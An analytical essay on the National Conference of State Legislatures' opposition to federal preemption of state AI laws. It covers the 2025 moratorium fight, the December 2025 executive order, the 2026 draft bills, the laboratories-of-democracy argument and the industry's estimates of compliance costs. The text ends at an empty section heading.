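# NCSL's federalism arguments on AI: states as laboratories versus a national standard

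## NCSL and the federal attempts to override state AI laws

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) is the bipartisan body that represents the legislatures of the US states, territories and commonwealths, and of Washington, D.C. It does research for legislators and their staff, holds an annual Legislative Summit, and lobbies the federal government on the legislatures' behalf. Since May 2025 it has opposed a series of federal proposals to override state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Its argument rests on the old idea that states are "laboratories of democracy", where each can try its own policy and the others can copy the successes and avoid the failures. The White House, much of the technology industry and a number of think tanks want a single national standard instead. They object to a "patchwork" of differing state laws that apply to one product or company. Congress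 has passed none of the proposals so far, but a presidential order has put pressure on the states.

### How NCSL takes a position

NCSL's lobbyists work from texts that its members have voted on. A policy directive is a standing position on federal policy with no expiry date, though NCSL's rules of procedure require the responsible committee to review it at least once every four years. A resolution lapses a year after the meeting that adopted it unless members reaffirm it. Both are written for an audience in Washington. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, explains in its preview *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* that they are not model bills for legislators to introduce at home.

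A draft NCSL position goes first to a standing committee and then to the business meeting at the annual summit. Each state has one vote, however many delegates it sends, and territories and D.C. count as states. The bylaws that NCSL's chief executive circulated to members require yes votes from three-fourths of the states that answered the latest quorum call (Storey (2025), in *Memorandum Regarding Proposed Amendments to NCSL Bylaws*). A summary by NCSL (2025) adds that the count includes states that abstain, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. With forty states present, thirty must vote yes, so eleven can block a position. With twenty, the smallest quorum for the business meeting, fifteen can commit the whole organization. A position can therefore pass without the agreement of all fifty legislatures, but it is hard to pass one on the votes of a single party, since neither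 party controls three-fourths of the legislatures.

Texts that a committee approves unanimously go on a consent calendar, the list for uncontested business. Texts that receive any no votes in committee go on the debate calendar, and any three jurisdictions can move a text there from the consent calendar. When a matter cannot wait for the summit, the Executive Committee can adopt a position of equal force by a vote of three-fourths of its legislator members present and voting.

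NCSL's rules require directives and resolutions from its standing committees to be consistent with state sovereignty and with protection from "unwarranted federal preemption" (Storey, 2026, *Memorandum Regarding Proposed Amendments to NCSL Rules of Procedure*). The word "unwarranted" leaves room for preemption that members think justified, but a member who thought Congress should take over AI law entirely would struggle to get a text saying so adopted. Because NCSL exists partly to defend state power, a unanimous vote there against preemption is weaker evidence than it looks that legislators of both parties weighed the case for national AI rules and rejected it.

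### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or a court can infer preemption, for instance because nobody could obey both laws at once.

How much room states keep depends on whether Congress sets a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, a standard that they may not exceed. Suppose a federal law required employers to tell job applicants when software ranks their applications, and Ohio also gave every rejected applicant the right to have a person review the decision. If the federal law were a floor, Ohio's law would stand, and an employer in Columbus would have to provide both the notice and the review. If it were a ceiling, the employer would have to provide only the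 notice.

Congress can limit a ceiling's reach with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that survive. If the clause saved state civil-rights law, the rejected applicant could still sue for discrimination in an Ohio court. A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period, and Congress can impose one without setting any federal rule. In that case, the Ohio applicant might get neither the notice nor the second look.

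States also face a constitutional limit where Congress has not acted. Courts have long read Congress's power over interstate commerce as implicitly restricting the states. This doctrine, the dormant Commerce Clause, limits state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it. A court would very probably strike down Ohio's rule if it exempted software written in Ohio. If the rule treated all vendors alike, a challenger would have to show that the burden on interstate commerce was clearly excessive compared with the local benefits, the test from the Supreme Court's decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Challengers often lose under that test. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court ruled against pork producers who had challenged a California animal-welfare law, even though nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states.

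### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

The first attempt came in May 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into the budget reconciliation bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped states and localities from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". It exempted laws that ease the deployment of AI, technology-neutral laws, cost-based fees and criminal penalties. The moratorium contained no federal protections to replace the state ones.

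On 14 May, NCSL (2025) opposed the moratorium in a letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By then, at least 45 states and Puerto Rico had introduced about 550 AI bills in that year's sessions. A week later Barrie Tabin, who leads NCSL's technology lobbying, told a committee of the Vermont legislature that the letter was based on a resolution members had approved unanimously in August 2024, before they had a moratorium to consider (Tabin, 2025, *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*).

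Tabin also pointed to a procedural weakness. A reconciliation bill can pass the Senate by simple majority, but under the Byrd Rule senators can challenge any provision whose effect on the budget is incidental to a policy change. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet networks in places that lack them. This linked the provision to the budget and gave states a financial reason to comply. On 24 June NCSL (2025) published a second letter, addressed to all senators, from its Executive Committee and its president, Wayne Harper, a Republican leader in the Utah Senate. They objected to both the moratorium and the broadband condition.

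On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates how unpopular preemption was, because Senator Ted Cruz, its main backer in the Senate, voted for removal after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed. The vote did show that hardly any senator would keep supporting a ban without accompanying federal rules once it was going to lose.

NCSL's 2024 AI resolution was about to lapse that summer. NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2025), the committee's papers for the August summit in Boston, includes a proposal to turn it into a directive. The following year's papers treat the directive as an existing text, so members evidently adopted it. This gave NCSL a permanent position against AI preemption by Congress, federal agencies or the administration.

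### The defense bill and the executive order

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on November 19 that Republican leaders were circulating new preemption language. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise hoped to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reports that President Trump publicly asked Congress for the provision. The attorneys general who opposed it came from both parties. Congress passed the defense bill in December without any AI preemption.

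The White House was already preparing to act alone. On 26 November, Doris Matsui, a Democratic representative from California, objected in writing to a reported draft executive order. Matsui (2025) described a plan to identify "onerous" state AI laws and withhold broadband money from states that kept them.

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, under the title "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". A president cannot preempt state law by decree. That takes an act of Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress has given it. So the order worked by indirect means:

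- The Attorney General was to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws risked losing the BEAD money left over after network construction.
- White House officials were to write recommendations for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws.

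NCSL responded on 19 December in a joint statement with other organizations.

The order seems to have slowed some states and not others. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) says the broadband threat made Virginia lawmakers hold back on AI bills, and describes direct pressure on Republicans in Florida and Utah. Bills stall for many reasons, so the Virginia claim is a judgment by people who follow the legislature closely rather than a measured effect. The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for the list of onerous laws. The volume of state AI legislation kept rising nationwide, and in June ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more, six months after the president had warned them not to.

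### The framework and the draft bill of 2026

The recommendations the order called for came out on 20 March 2026. They covered seven areas, from child protection to workforce training, and had no legal force. The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to keep states from regulating AI development at all. States would have kept their general laws on fraud, consumers and children, their zoning powers and the rules for their own use of AI. This account comes from the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The association speaks for governors and takes positions separately from NCSL.

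On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would impose federal safety duties on the largest AI developers and, in return, preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Much of the argument that followed was about whether states could go beyond the federal standards. More than 130 organizations signed a letter against the bill, quoted in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026): "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it."

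NCSL's closest thing to a reply is a proposed amended AI directive, which does not name the bill. The co-chairs of its technology committee, Cindy Ryu of Washington and Paul Cutler of Utah, proposed it for the July summit in Chicago, and it appears in NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2026). It still opposes preemption, but it also asks that federal policy include "clear savings clauses", transition periods and ways for states to keep enforcing their laws. Savings clauses are only worth asking for if a federal law may be coming, so the co-chairs had probably begun to plan for one.

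Press coverage of these fights often features open letters from hundreds of state legislators. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a policy nonprofit, organized the letters, which express the signers' own positions, not NCSL's. The first, dated 3 June 2025, had 260 signers and opposed the moratorium, the National Law Review reported. In November 2025 more than 290 legislators signed another against preemption in the defense bill, according to MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. More than 200 legislators from 42 states signed the letter of 16 June 2026 against the Great American AI Act, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* notes that 51 of them had also signed the June 2025 letter. The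 country has about 7,400 state legislators, so even the largest letter had signatures from roughly 4 percent of them. The letters are good evidence that opposition crosses party lines and reaches most states, but they can't show what a majority of legislators think, and no legislature voted on them.

### Congress in December 2026

The Great American AI Act did not become law. Jung (2026) argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that preemption would need a deal between the parties, but no such deal reached a vote over the summer. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. In late September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described congressional action on the dangers of AI before the November elections as unlikely.

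In April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. According to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*, administration officials began to take the national security risks of AI seriously after the announcement, having previously dismissed them and mostly responded to AI by trying to preempt state safety laws.

Three major bills on advanced AI were before Congress or in draft by 4 December, and none would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one with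 a Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The third is a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, who had backed a three-year preemption six months earlier. Obernolte, her partner on the earlier version, has not formally joined the new bill, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

In terms of the Ohio example, all three bills are closer to a floor than to a ceiling, which is the form NCSL has asked for. They have not ended the argument over preemption. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported on 2 December that a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate offered competing views on it. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one, which will be under Democratic control.

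## NCSL's case for leaving AI law to the states

NCSL's position on AI applies its general Federalism directive, which it calls its cornerstone policy. The directive covers what Congress, federal agencies and federal courts owe the states on any subject. Its current text dates from the Boston summit of August 2025, when NCSL's *Consent Calendar* (2025) listed it as uncontested business. The AI policy adds specific demands, and NCSL's letters apply both policies to whatever Congress is considering.

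### The laboratory argument

In the directive, NCSL argues that federalism protects liberty, makes governments more accountable, and lets the country innovate with less risk. The claim about innovation matters most for AI. To support it, NCSL quotes Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that "a single courageous state may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory".

The line comes from Justice Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required a license to make and sell ice, and officials could refuse one where existing plants already met local demand. When Liebmann built an ice plant in Oklahoma City without a license, a licensed competitor sued to stop him. The Supreme Court held that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment. Brandeis thought the Court should have let Oklahoma try the law, whether or not it was good economics.

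In his dissent, Brandeis argued that federal judges should leave a state law alone. He was not writing about Congress, and nothing in the dissent limits Congress's power to override a state. NCSL draws a reasonable policy argument from it. When nobody knows the right rule, fifty legislatures can try several, and a bad rule does most of its harm in one state. If Congress picks a bad rule, the harm is national and no state has a different rule to compare it with.

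The laboratories argument works best when an experiment's effects stay within the state. Brandeis added the words "without risk to the rest of the country". An Ohio rule on how Ohio employers use hiring software would mostly affect Ohio, but an Ohio rule on how a company trains a model that it sells everywhere would probably affect other states too, because the company is unlikely to train a separate model for Ohio. NCSL does not draw this distinction in the directive.

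NCSL also says there that states are "inherently capable of moving more quickly than the federal Congress" to correct errors. It offers no evidence, but the claim is plausible as a generalization, because most state legislatures meet every year and most bills in the US Senate need sixty votes to get past a filibuster. "Inherently" is too strong, since the Texas legislature meets in regular session only every other year. A state that legislates quickly may also make more errors.

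NCSL was franker about this in an older version, found in the papers its law and justice committee prepared in 2023. It stated that "failure is a risk associated with experimentation" and asked federal officials to let states act and evaluate before judging the results. The 2025 text has no such sentence. NCSL may have wanted a shorter directive, since it also cut a passage on property takings. But the admission helped its case, because if states are laboratories, some of their laws will fail, and a failed law is then a poor reason for Congress to stop states from experimenting.

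### When NCSL would accept preemption

NCSL does not claim in the directive that preemption is always wrong, and it acknowledges that the Supremacy Clause gives Congress the power. It asks Congress never to use that power without "substantial justification, compelling need, and broad consensus". The 2025 text adds definitions that the 2023 papers lacked:

- A substantial justification is a reason so significant that preemption is necessary to achieve a particular national objective, or to resolve a direct conflict between state and federal law.
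- A compelling need exists where states cannot manage an issue effectively. NCSL's examples are national security, public health emergencies and large-scale disasters.
- Broad consensus means widespread bipartisan support among the states as well as in the federal government.

Preemption must also rest clearly on a provision of the Constitution, and its supporters must clearly show three things:

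1. State laws have produced "widespread and serious conflicts" that severely burden the national economy or other national goals.
2. Solving the problem is necessary, and not merely desirable, to achieve a compelling national interest.
3. Preemption is the only reasonable way to solve it.

This is a demanding test, and much depends on what counts as a conflict. If Ohio required a human review for rejected job applicants and Michigan required only a notice, an employer in both states could obey both laws, at some cost. But if Ohio required vendors to adjust their software so that it recommends men and women at similar rates, and Michigan forbade the adjustment, no single version of the software would be legal in both states. Complying with many different but compatible laws could still be expensive enough to be a severe burden, but NCSL's wording makes that harder to argue.

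The requirement also counts only conflicts that state laws have already caused. Supporters of a moratorium wanted to prevent a patchwork of state laws, but under NCSL's test they would have had to wait until those laws caused conflicts.

The part of the test that requires consensus among the states comes close to giving NCSL a veto. NCSL represents the state legislatures, so if it opposes a bill, it can cite its own opposition as evidence that there is no consensus.

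The demand that preemption be used only when there is no other reasonable means leaves room for states to coordinate instead, as they have in insurance. The policy on insurance in NCSL's *Consent Calendar* (2026) endorses a commission, created by an interstate compact, that reviews life insurance products under uniform national standards. Nothing comparable exists for AI, and a supporter of preemption could fairly ask how long Congress should wait for it.

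Under the directive, Congress should also give state leaders notice and a chance to comment, and members should find out which of their own state's laws a bill would override before they vote. There was little time for this with the ten-year moratorium. House Republicans released the text on 11 May 2025, and the committee began voting on the bill two days later.

NCSL says that conditions on federal grants should relate to the purpose of the money and that existing grants "should not automatically become subject to new conditions". These principles are about grants in general, but they apply closely to the dispute over broadband funding. Congress created the BEAD broadband program in 2021, years before the Senate's moratorium and President Trump's order tied the program's money to state AI laws, which have little to do with building broadband networks.

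### How the AI policy changed from 2024 to 2026

NCSL's opposition to AI preemption became firmer over time. In a 2024 resolution introduced by Representative Jason Saine, a North Carolina Republican, NCSL stated only that preemption "could interfere with state efforts" and undermine public trust. It asked Congress to consult the states, to support their ability to pass their own laws, and not to usurp fields that states traditionally oversee. These requests justified opposing the moratorium in May 2025, since a ban on enforcing state laws goes against all of them, but they did not commit NCSL to opposing every form of preemption.

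Representative Angelo Puppolo of Massachusetts introduced the 2025 directive, and the committee's papers came out shortly after the Senate had voted down the moratorium. In the papers, NCSL "strongly opposes any attempt by Congress, federal agencies or the administration" to preempt state AI laws, and the earlier "could interfere" is now "would interfere". NCSL also asks for a federal floor that states could build on, a "strong baseline" covering data privacy, transparency in decisions made with AI, and human oversight of critical systems. People would have a right to know when an AI system is in use, what it is for, how it reaches decisions and what data it collects.

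The 2026 text keeps the opposition word for word and is much longer. Apart from savings clauses and transition periods, its main additions are:

- Federal money, data and technical help for state and local enforcement.
- A risk-based approach, which puts oversight first where an AI system could clearly harm people's rights, safety or economic opportunity.
- A voluntary national system for reporting AI failures and unexpected harmful behavior.
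- Mandatory reporting for models whose capabilities pose significant risks to national security or public safety.
- Mandatory evaluations of the most advanced generative systems before deployment, to find out for instance whether they could help someone cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

The demand for evaluations is the biggest change. In 2025 NCSL mostly asked Congress to set general protections and leave the states alone. Now it also wants the federal government to provide for evaluations, which few states could do well because evaluators of nuclear or biological risks may need classified knowledge. The text suggests a rough division of labor in which federal officials would see to the testing of the most dangerous models, and states would write rules for sectors such as employment, housing, education, health care and elections. NCSL does not say that states should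 stay out of model safety, and it asks that the evaluations include "coordination with state authority".

NCSL's policy asks for a strong baseline of protections in one passage and, in another, for "narrow baseline expectations for clearly defined high-risk uses" that avoid unnecessary burdens on business. The two are compatible, because a law can be strict about a few uses without covering the rest. But a member of Congress could cite the policy in support of either light or heavy federal regulation. The wording is probably mixed because the policy needs the support of three-fourths of the states.

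The committee's edits before the summit mostly moved the policy toward regulation. Compared with the draft in NCSL's committee papers, the version on the consent calendar adds election deepfakes to the list of malicious uses, employment to the list of high-stakes government functions, and civil rights problems to the incidents worth reporting. The policy still reached the consent calendar, so nobody on the committee voted against it.

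The committee's papers label the 2026 text an amended directive, but the consent calendar labels it a resolution, which would lapse after a year. The calendar's label is probably a clerical error, because the text lacks the "whereas" and "be it resolved" clauses that NCSL's resolutions use. The final vote is unconfirmed, but members probably adopted the text, since the contents of NCSL's *Debate Calendar* (2026) include no technology items and there is no sign that anyone contested it. If members did not adopt it, the 2025 directive remains in force. Either way, NCSL opposes all preemption of state AI law.

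### The letter of June 2025

NCSL's Executive Committee put the case to senators in its letter of June 2025 against the moratorium. The argument had five parts.

NCSL's case began with state authority. States have long used their general power to legislate to protect residents from fraud, discrimination and dangerous products. The moratorium would have removed much of that power over AI for ten years. The argument is about who should decide, and it holds even if a state decides badly.

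NCSL next argued that state legislators have local knowledge because they are closer than Congress to the people and businesses their laws affect. That is a good reason for states to regulate things that differ from place to place, such as water use or farming, but a weaker one for hiring software, which works the same way in Ohio and Oregon. The argument is stronger for AI when it concerns values, which NCSL also mentions in its directive, because one state may accept less convenient services in return for more privacy and another may not.

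NCSL also argued that states can respond faster as the technology changes. AI in 2025 was changing within months, and a ten-year ban on state regulation would have lasted until 2035. This argument is weaker against a shorter preemption, such as the three years proposed in the draft Great American AI Act of 2026.

The strongest argument against this particular proposal was that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law and the moratorium came with no federal rules. Supporters replied that general laws on fraud and discrimination would still apply, but those laws do not require an employer, for example, to tell applicants about its software. The argument from federal inaction is much weaker when a bill contains real federal duties, as the 2026 draft did. NCSL then has to explain why the federal rules are insufficient, or why states should be free to add to them.

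Finally, NCSL warned that vague terms would lead to litigation. The House text defined an automated decision system broadly enough to include software that uses statistics to produce a score, if the score materially influences a human decision. That could cover a credit score or a tool that ranks job applicants. Courts would have had to decide whether each state law regulated AI or employment and lending in general. Until they did, companies would not have known which laws to obey. Certainty for companies was a main reason for the moratorium, so this objection should have worried its supporters too.

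The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes NCSL as calling the moratorium "a clear overreach that undermines cooperative federalism". It also cites NCSL's more concrete objections, that the moratorium would endanger children's privacy and safety and threaten infrastructure investment.

### How much the Constitution helps NCSL

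NCSL's constitutional argument helps very little against an ordinary federal statute, because Congress may regulate interstate commerce. NCSL cites *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because having a gun there is not an economic activity. NCSL concludes that Congress should not use its commerce power without a compelling need. The Court did not hold that, though it may be good advice. *Lopez* limits the kinds of activity Congress can regulate, and selling AI products nationwide is clearly economic activity.

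Congress has used this power to set both floors and ceilings for state regulation. Good Authority's *Both Democrats and Republicans care about states rights when it suits them* gives an example of each. The Card Act of 2009 created rules for credit cards and let states add more, while a Republican-led amendment to the Consumer Product Safety Act set federal rules for electric bicycles and overrode stricter state laws. A court would very probably uphold an AI law of either type.

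A moratorium with no federal rules behind it is a closer legal question. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting. Congress can displace state law by regulating people and companies, but it cannot tell legislatures what they may not enact. NCSL takes a similar view in its Federalism directive, describing preemption as the federal government "assuming responsibility for regulating". By that description, a moratorium without federal regulation is not proper preemption.

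Defenders of a moratorium can reasonably reply that it could give AI companies a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. In *Murphy*, the Court approved of a 1978 law that deregulated airlines and barred states from regulating fares and routes, because the law gave airlines that kind of right. Congress never passed the AI moratorium, so no court has had to choose between these arguments.

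NCSL has a much stronger case against the executive branch. Its directive says that an agency needs express authority from Congress to preempt state law. Courts require somewhat less, since an agency acting within its powers can sometimes preempt without express permission, but an executive order gives an agency no new powers. Similarly, Congress can attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly and they relate to the program's purpose, but a president who adds an AI condition to a broadband program has to find the authority for it in the law Congress wrote.

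The administration also turned to the dormant Commerce Clause. In August 2025 the Justice Department asked the public to identify state laws that significantly harm the national economy or interstate commerce, and NCSL submitted a comment in September. In its Federalism directive, which sets out its standing position on the doctrine, NCSL asks the Supreme Court to interpret the doctrine with restraint and quotes the *National Pork Producers* decision in support.

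### Whether NCSL is consistent

NCSL's Federalism directive calls for a judgment on each proposal, but its AI policy rejects them all in advance. In August 2025, NCSL could reasonably have found that no AI proposal met the directive's conditions, because few broad state AI laws had taken effect and it was hard to show that they had caused severe conflicts. But neither the 2025 nor the 2026 version of the AI policy mentions those conditions, and "any attempt" includes bills that nobody has written yet.

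NCSL's request for savings clauses does not settle whether it accepts any preemption, because such a clause is useful even in a law that Congress means only as a floor. The clause makes courts less likely to infer preemption that Congress did not intend.

NCSL's internet and electronic commerce directive used to create a sharper inconsistency. The 2024 version opposed "blanket" preemption of state data privacy laws but conceded that "there may be a need for uniformity in the regulatory environment" because the internet is interstate. Companies deliver most AI services over the internet, so the same reasoning applies to them. The concession is absent from the version on the August 2025 consent calendar, which came before members at the same summit as the new AI directive. The change made NCSL's position more consistent, even though the internet was still interstate. NCSL most likely dropped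 the concession because, after the moratorium fight, members did not want to leave a sentence that supporters of preemption could quote.

Even so, NCSL opposes only blanket preemption on privacy, and its other policies are more flexible than the one on AI. In its 2025 banking directive, NCSL acknowledges that a uniform national credit reporting system benefits the economy, and it does not oppose preemption there "in limited areas". It objects to the part of the arrangement that has kept states from stopping misleading uses of consumers' credit information. As a fallback on data breach laws, NCSL asks in the same directive that any federal preemption override only the state laws that are inconsistent with the federal standard.

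NCSL could take a similar approach to AI by accepting a single national procedure for pre-deployment evaluations while still defending state laws on how employers, landlords and hospitals use AI. Evaluations are the obvious place for a uniform rule, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous in every state, and NCSL already wants Congress to require evaluations. The risk is that a federal evaluator might be underfunded or too close to the companies, and states would be barred from making up for it with stricter rules. NCSL may also see no reason to offer the concession before Congress offers something in return.

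## The case for one national standard, and the replies

Supporters of a national standard disagree about how much state law it should replace. In Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), 43 organizations, most of them free-market groups, asked Congress on 28 January to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while it works out a permanent framework. Existing laws would keep applying to AI in the meantime. The signers include the R Street Institute, a think tank, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

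R Street's Adam Thierer had been more specific a few months earlier. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he asked Congress to preempt state rules on the most advanced models and state requirements for bias audits. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues for going to Congress as well as the courts because a lawsuit can remove only one law at a time, and the challenger has to prove that law unconstitutional.

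### The cost of complying with many rules

The signers argue that a patchwork of state laws raises compliance costs, that companies pass these costs on as higher prices, and that large firms can absorb costs that startups cannot. Thierer adds that states may define basic terms such as "high risk" and "consequential decision" in dozens of ways. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that the main problem for startups is inconsistency among the rules rather than any single rule.

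How serious this is depends on whether the rules merely differ or conflict. Suppose a company with six employees sells software that ranks job applicants in Ohio, Indiana and Kentucky. Suppose also that Ohio requires employers to tell applicants about the software, Indiana requires a yearly bias test, and Kentucky requires a person to review every rejection. The company can build one version that supports all three requirements and sell it everywhere. If that costs $60,000 a year, a company with 20 customers has to recover $3,000 from each, while a rival with 2,000 customers needs only $30 from each. The signers are right that costs like these favor large firms.

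If Kentucky also required a yearly bias test, with a different formula and deadline from Indiana's, the company could still obey both laws, but it would pay for two tests, and applicants might be no better protected. A common test would save money with little loss to anyone.

State laws can also conflict. Say Ohio requires the company to keep applicants' data for three years, so that officials can check for discrimination, and Kentucky requires it to delete the data within 30 days. The company can sort most applications by state, but someone who lives in Covington, Kentucky, may apply for a job across the river in Cincinnati. If Ohio's law covers every job in Ohio and Kentucky's covers every Kentucky resident, the company can't obey both.

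CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, described a similar problem at the December 2026 panel that Keith covered. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect or keep to do it. He also warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult.

On fragmentation, NCSL replies that uniformity "must be earned through collaborative policymaking". Its president and president-elect likewise called for "partnership, not preemption" in a November 2025 statement, summarized in MLex's *NCSL says US federal effort to override, restrict state AI regulation* (2025). This is a good answer to the Covington problem, since Ohio and Kentucky could agree that the law of the place of work applies. Congress could also enact that rule without writing a national hiring law. NCSL's answer is less convincing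 on the duplicate bias tests. Each legislature may prefer its own formula, and delay does the legislatures little harm while the company pays for both tests every year.

Differences between state laws have rarely been enough to make Congress act. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed how Congress had handled earlier technologies. They found that Congress usually preempts state law where a market is truly national and economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice, and that it usually sets a federal rule in its place. In one of their examples, food manufacturers facing a wave of state labeling bills in the late 1980s asked for a national rule, and Congress wrote a strict one that states could enforce but not change.

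### How many state laws bind AI companies

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state AI bills. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted over 1,100 in 2025. But most bills fail, and many that pass do not regulate companies. NCSL counted about 100 AI measures adopted or enacted in 38 states that year. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) cites a higher figure from NCSL's data, 131 laws in 40 states, and treats all of them as AI regulation.

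NCSL's data cover much more than regulation. *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, sorts 1,033 of the bills NCSL tracked in 2025. It puts 10.5 percent under private-sector use, 12.5 percent under government use, and 6 percent under studies. The private-sector share understates how many bills companies face, because bills in other categories, such as health care, can bind them too.

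A more useful count here is in Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*, which identifies 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could directly or indirectly affect private companies developing or deploying AI. Legislatures passed 20 of them. Comparing that with NCSL's total suggests that about a fifth of the year's measures affected private AI companies, although the two organizations use different definitions. The Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 such laws in 14 states from 2023 to 2025.

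Those figures include laws on companies that use AI but don't develop it, so even fewer laws bind developers. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covers laws that apply to private companies across sectors. Its short list of signed laws includes three from California and one each from Colorado and New York.

Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026, over 1,500 in 45 states by Engine's count. But they had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, slightly fewer than by the same date in 2025, according to a New York University count in Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). Engine also reports that legislators shifted from broad frameworks towards narrower rules on particular products and uses.

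The patchwork is therefore much smaller than the bill totals suggest. But the number of laws is a poor measure of burden, since a study commission in one state counts the same as a California law that binds every large developer.

### Estimates of what the patchwork costs

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue. To calculate the revenue, he starts with a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. He converts that gain into dollars for each year and multiplies it by 17.3 percent, the average share of GDP that the federal government collects in taxes.

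Wagener credits preemption with the entire gain, which implies that AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years unless Congress overrode state laws. If state laws held back a tenth of the gain, the same calculation would give $56 billion. The other $39 billion is savings on federal contracts, and it depends on his assumption that uniform rules would raise AI adoption among contractors by 20 percent. In another CCIA estimate, Wagener arrived at no more than $269 billion, less than half as much.

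Crenshaw and Richards also report an estimate by the Chamber of Commerce. It starts from a study of Colorado's 2024 AI law by the Common Sense Institute, a free-enterprise research group, which projected that the law would reduce productivity in the state by 1 percent. The Chamber put a decline of that size into a model of the national economy and got losses of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. This estimates the effect of applying one strict rule nationwide, not the effect of a patchwork of state laws, so a federal law copied from Colorado's would produce the same losses in the model.

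Crenshaw and Richards also cite a figure from privacy law, writing that new California rules will cost a small business in the state nearly $16,000 a year and that firms elsewhere would face significant costs to operate in every market. The $16,000 covers privacy and cybersecurity requirements as well as automated decisions, so the AI part is smaller. The local coffee shop in their example would almost certainly be exempt, because California's privacy law generally applies only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $26 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 Californians or households, or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

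The Chamber's survey evidence is more modest. It found that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws, and a third said they would scale down their use of AI under rules like those of Colorado and California. The survey recorded worries and predictions rather than actual costs. The argument that fixed costs weigh most on small firms is sound without these numbers, but they don't show how large the problem is.

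### When one state's rules reach the others

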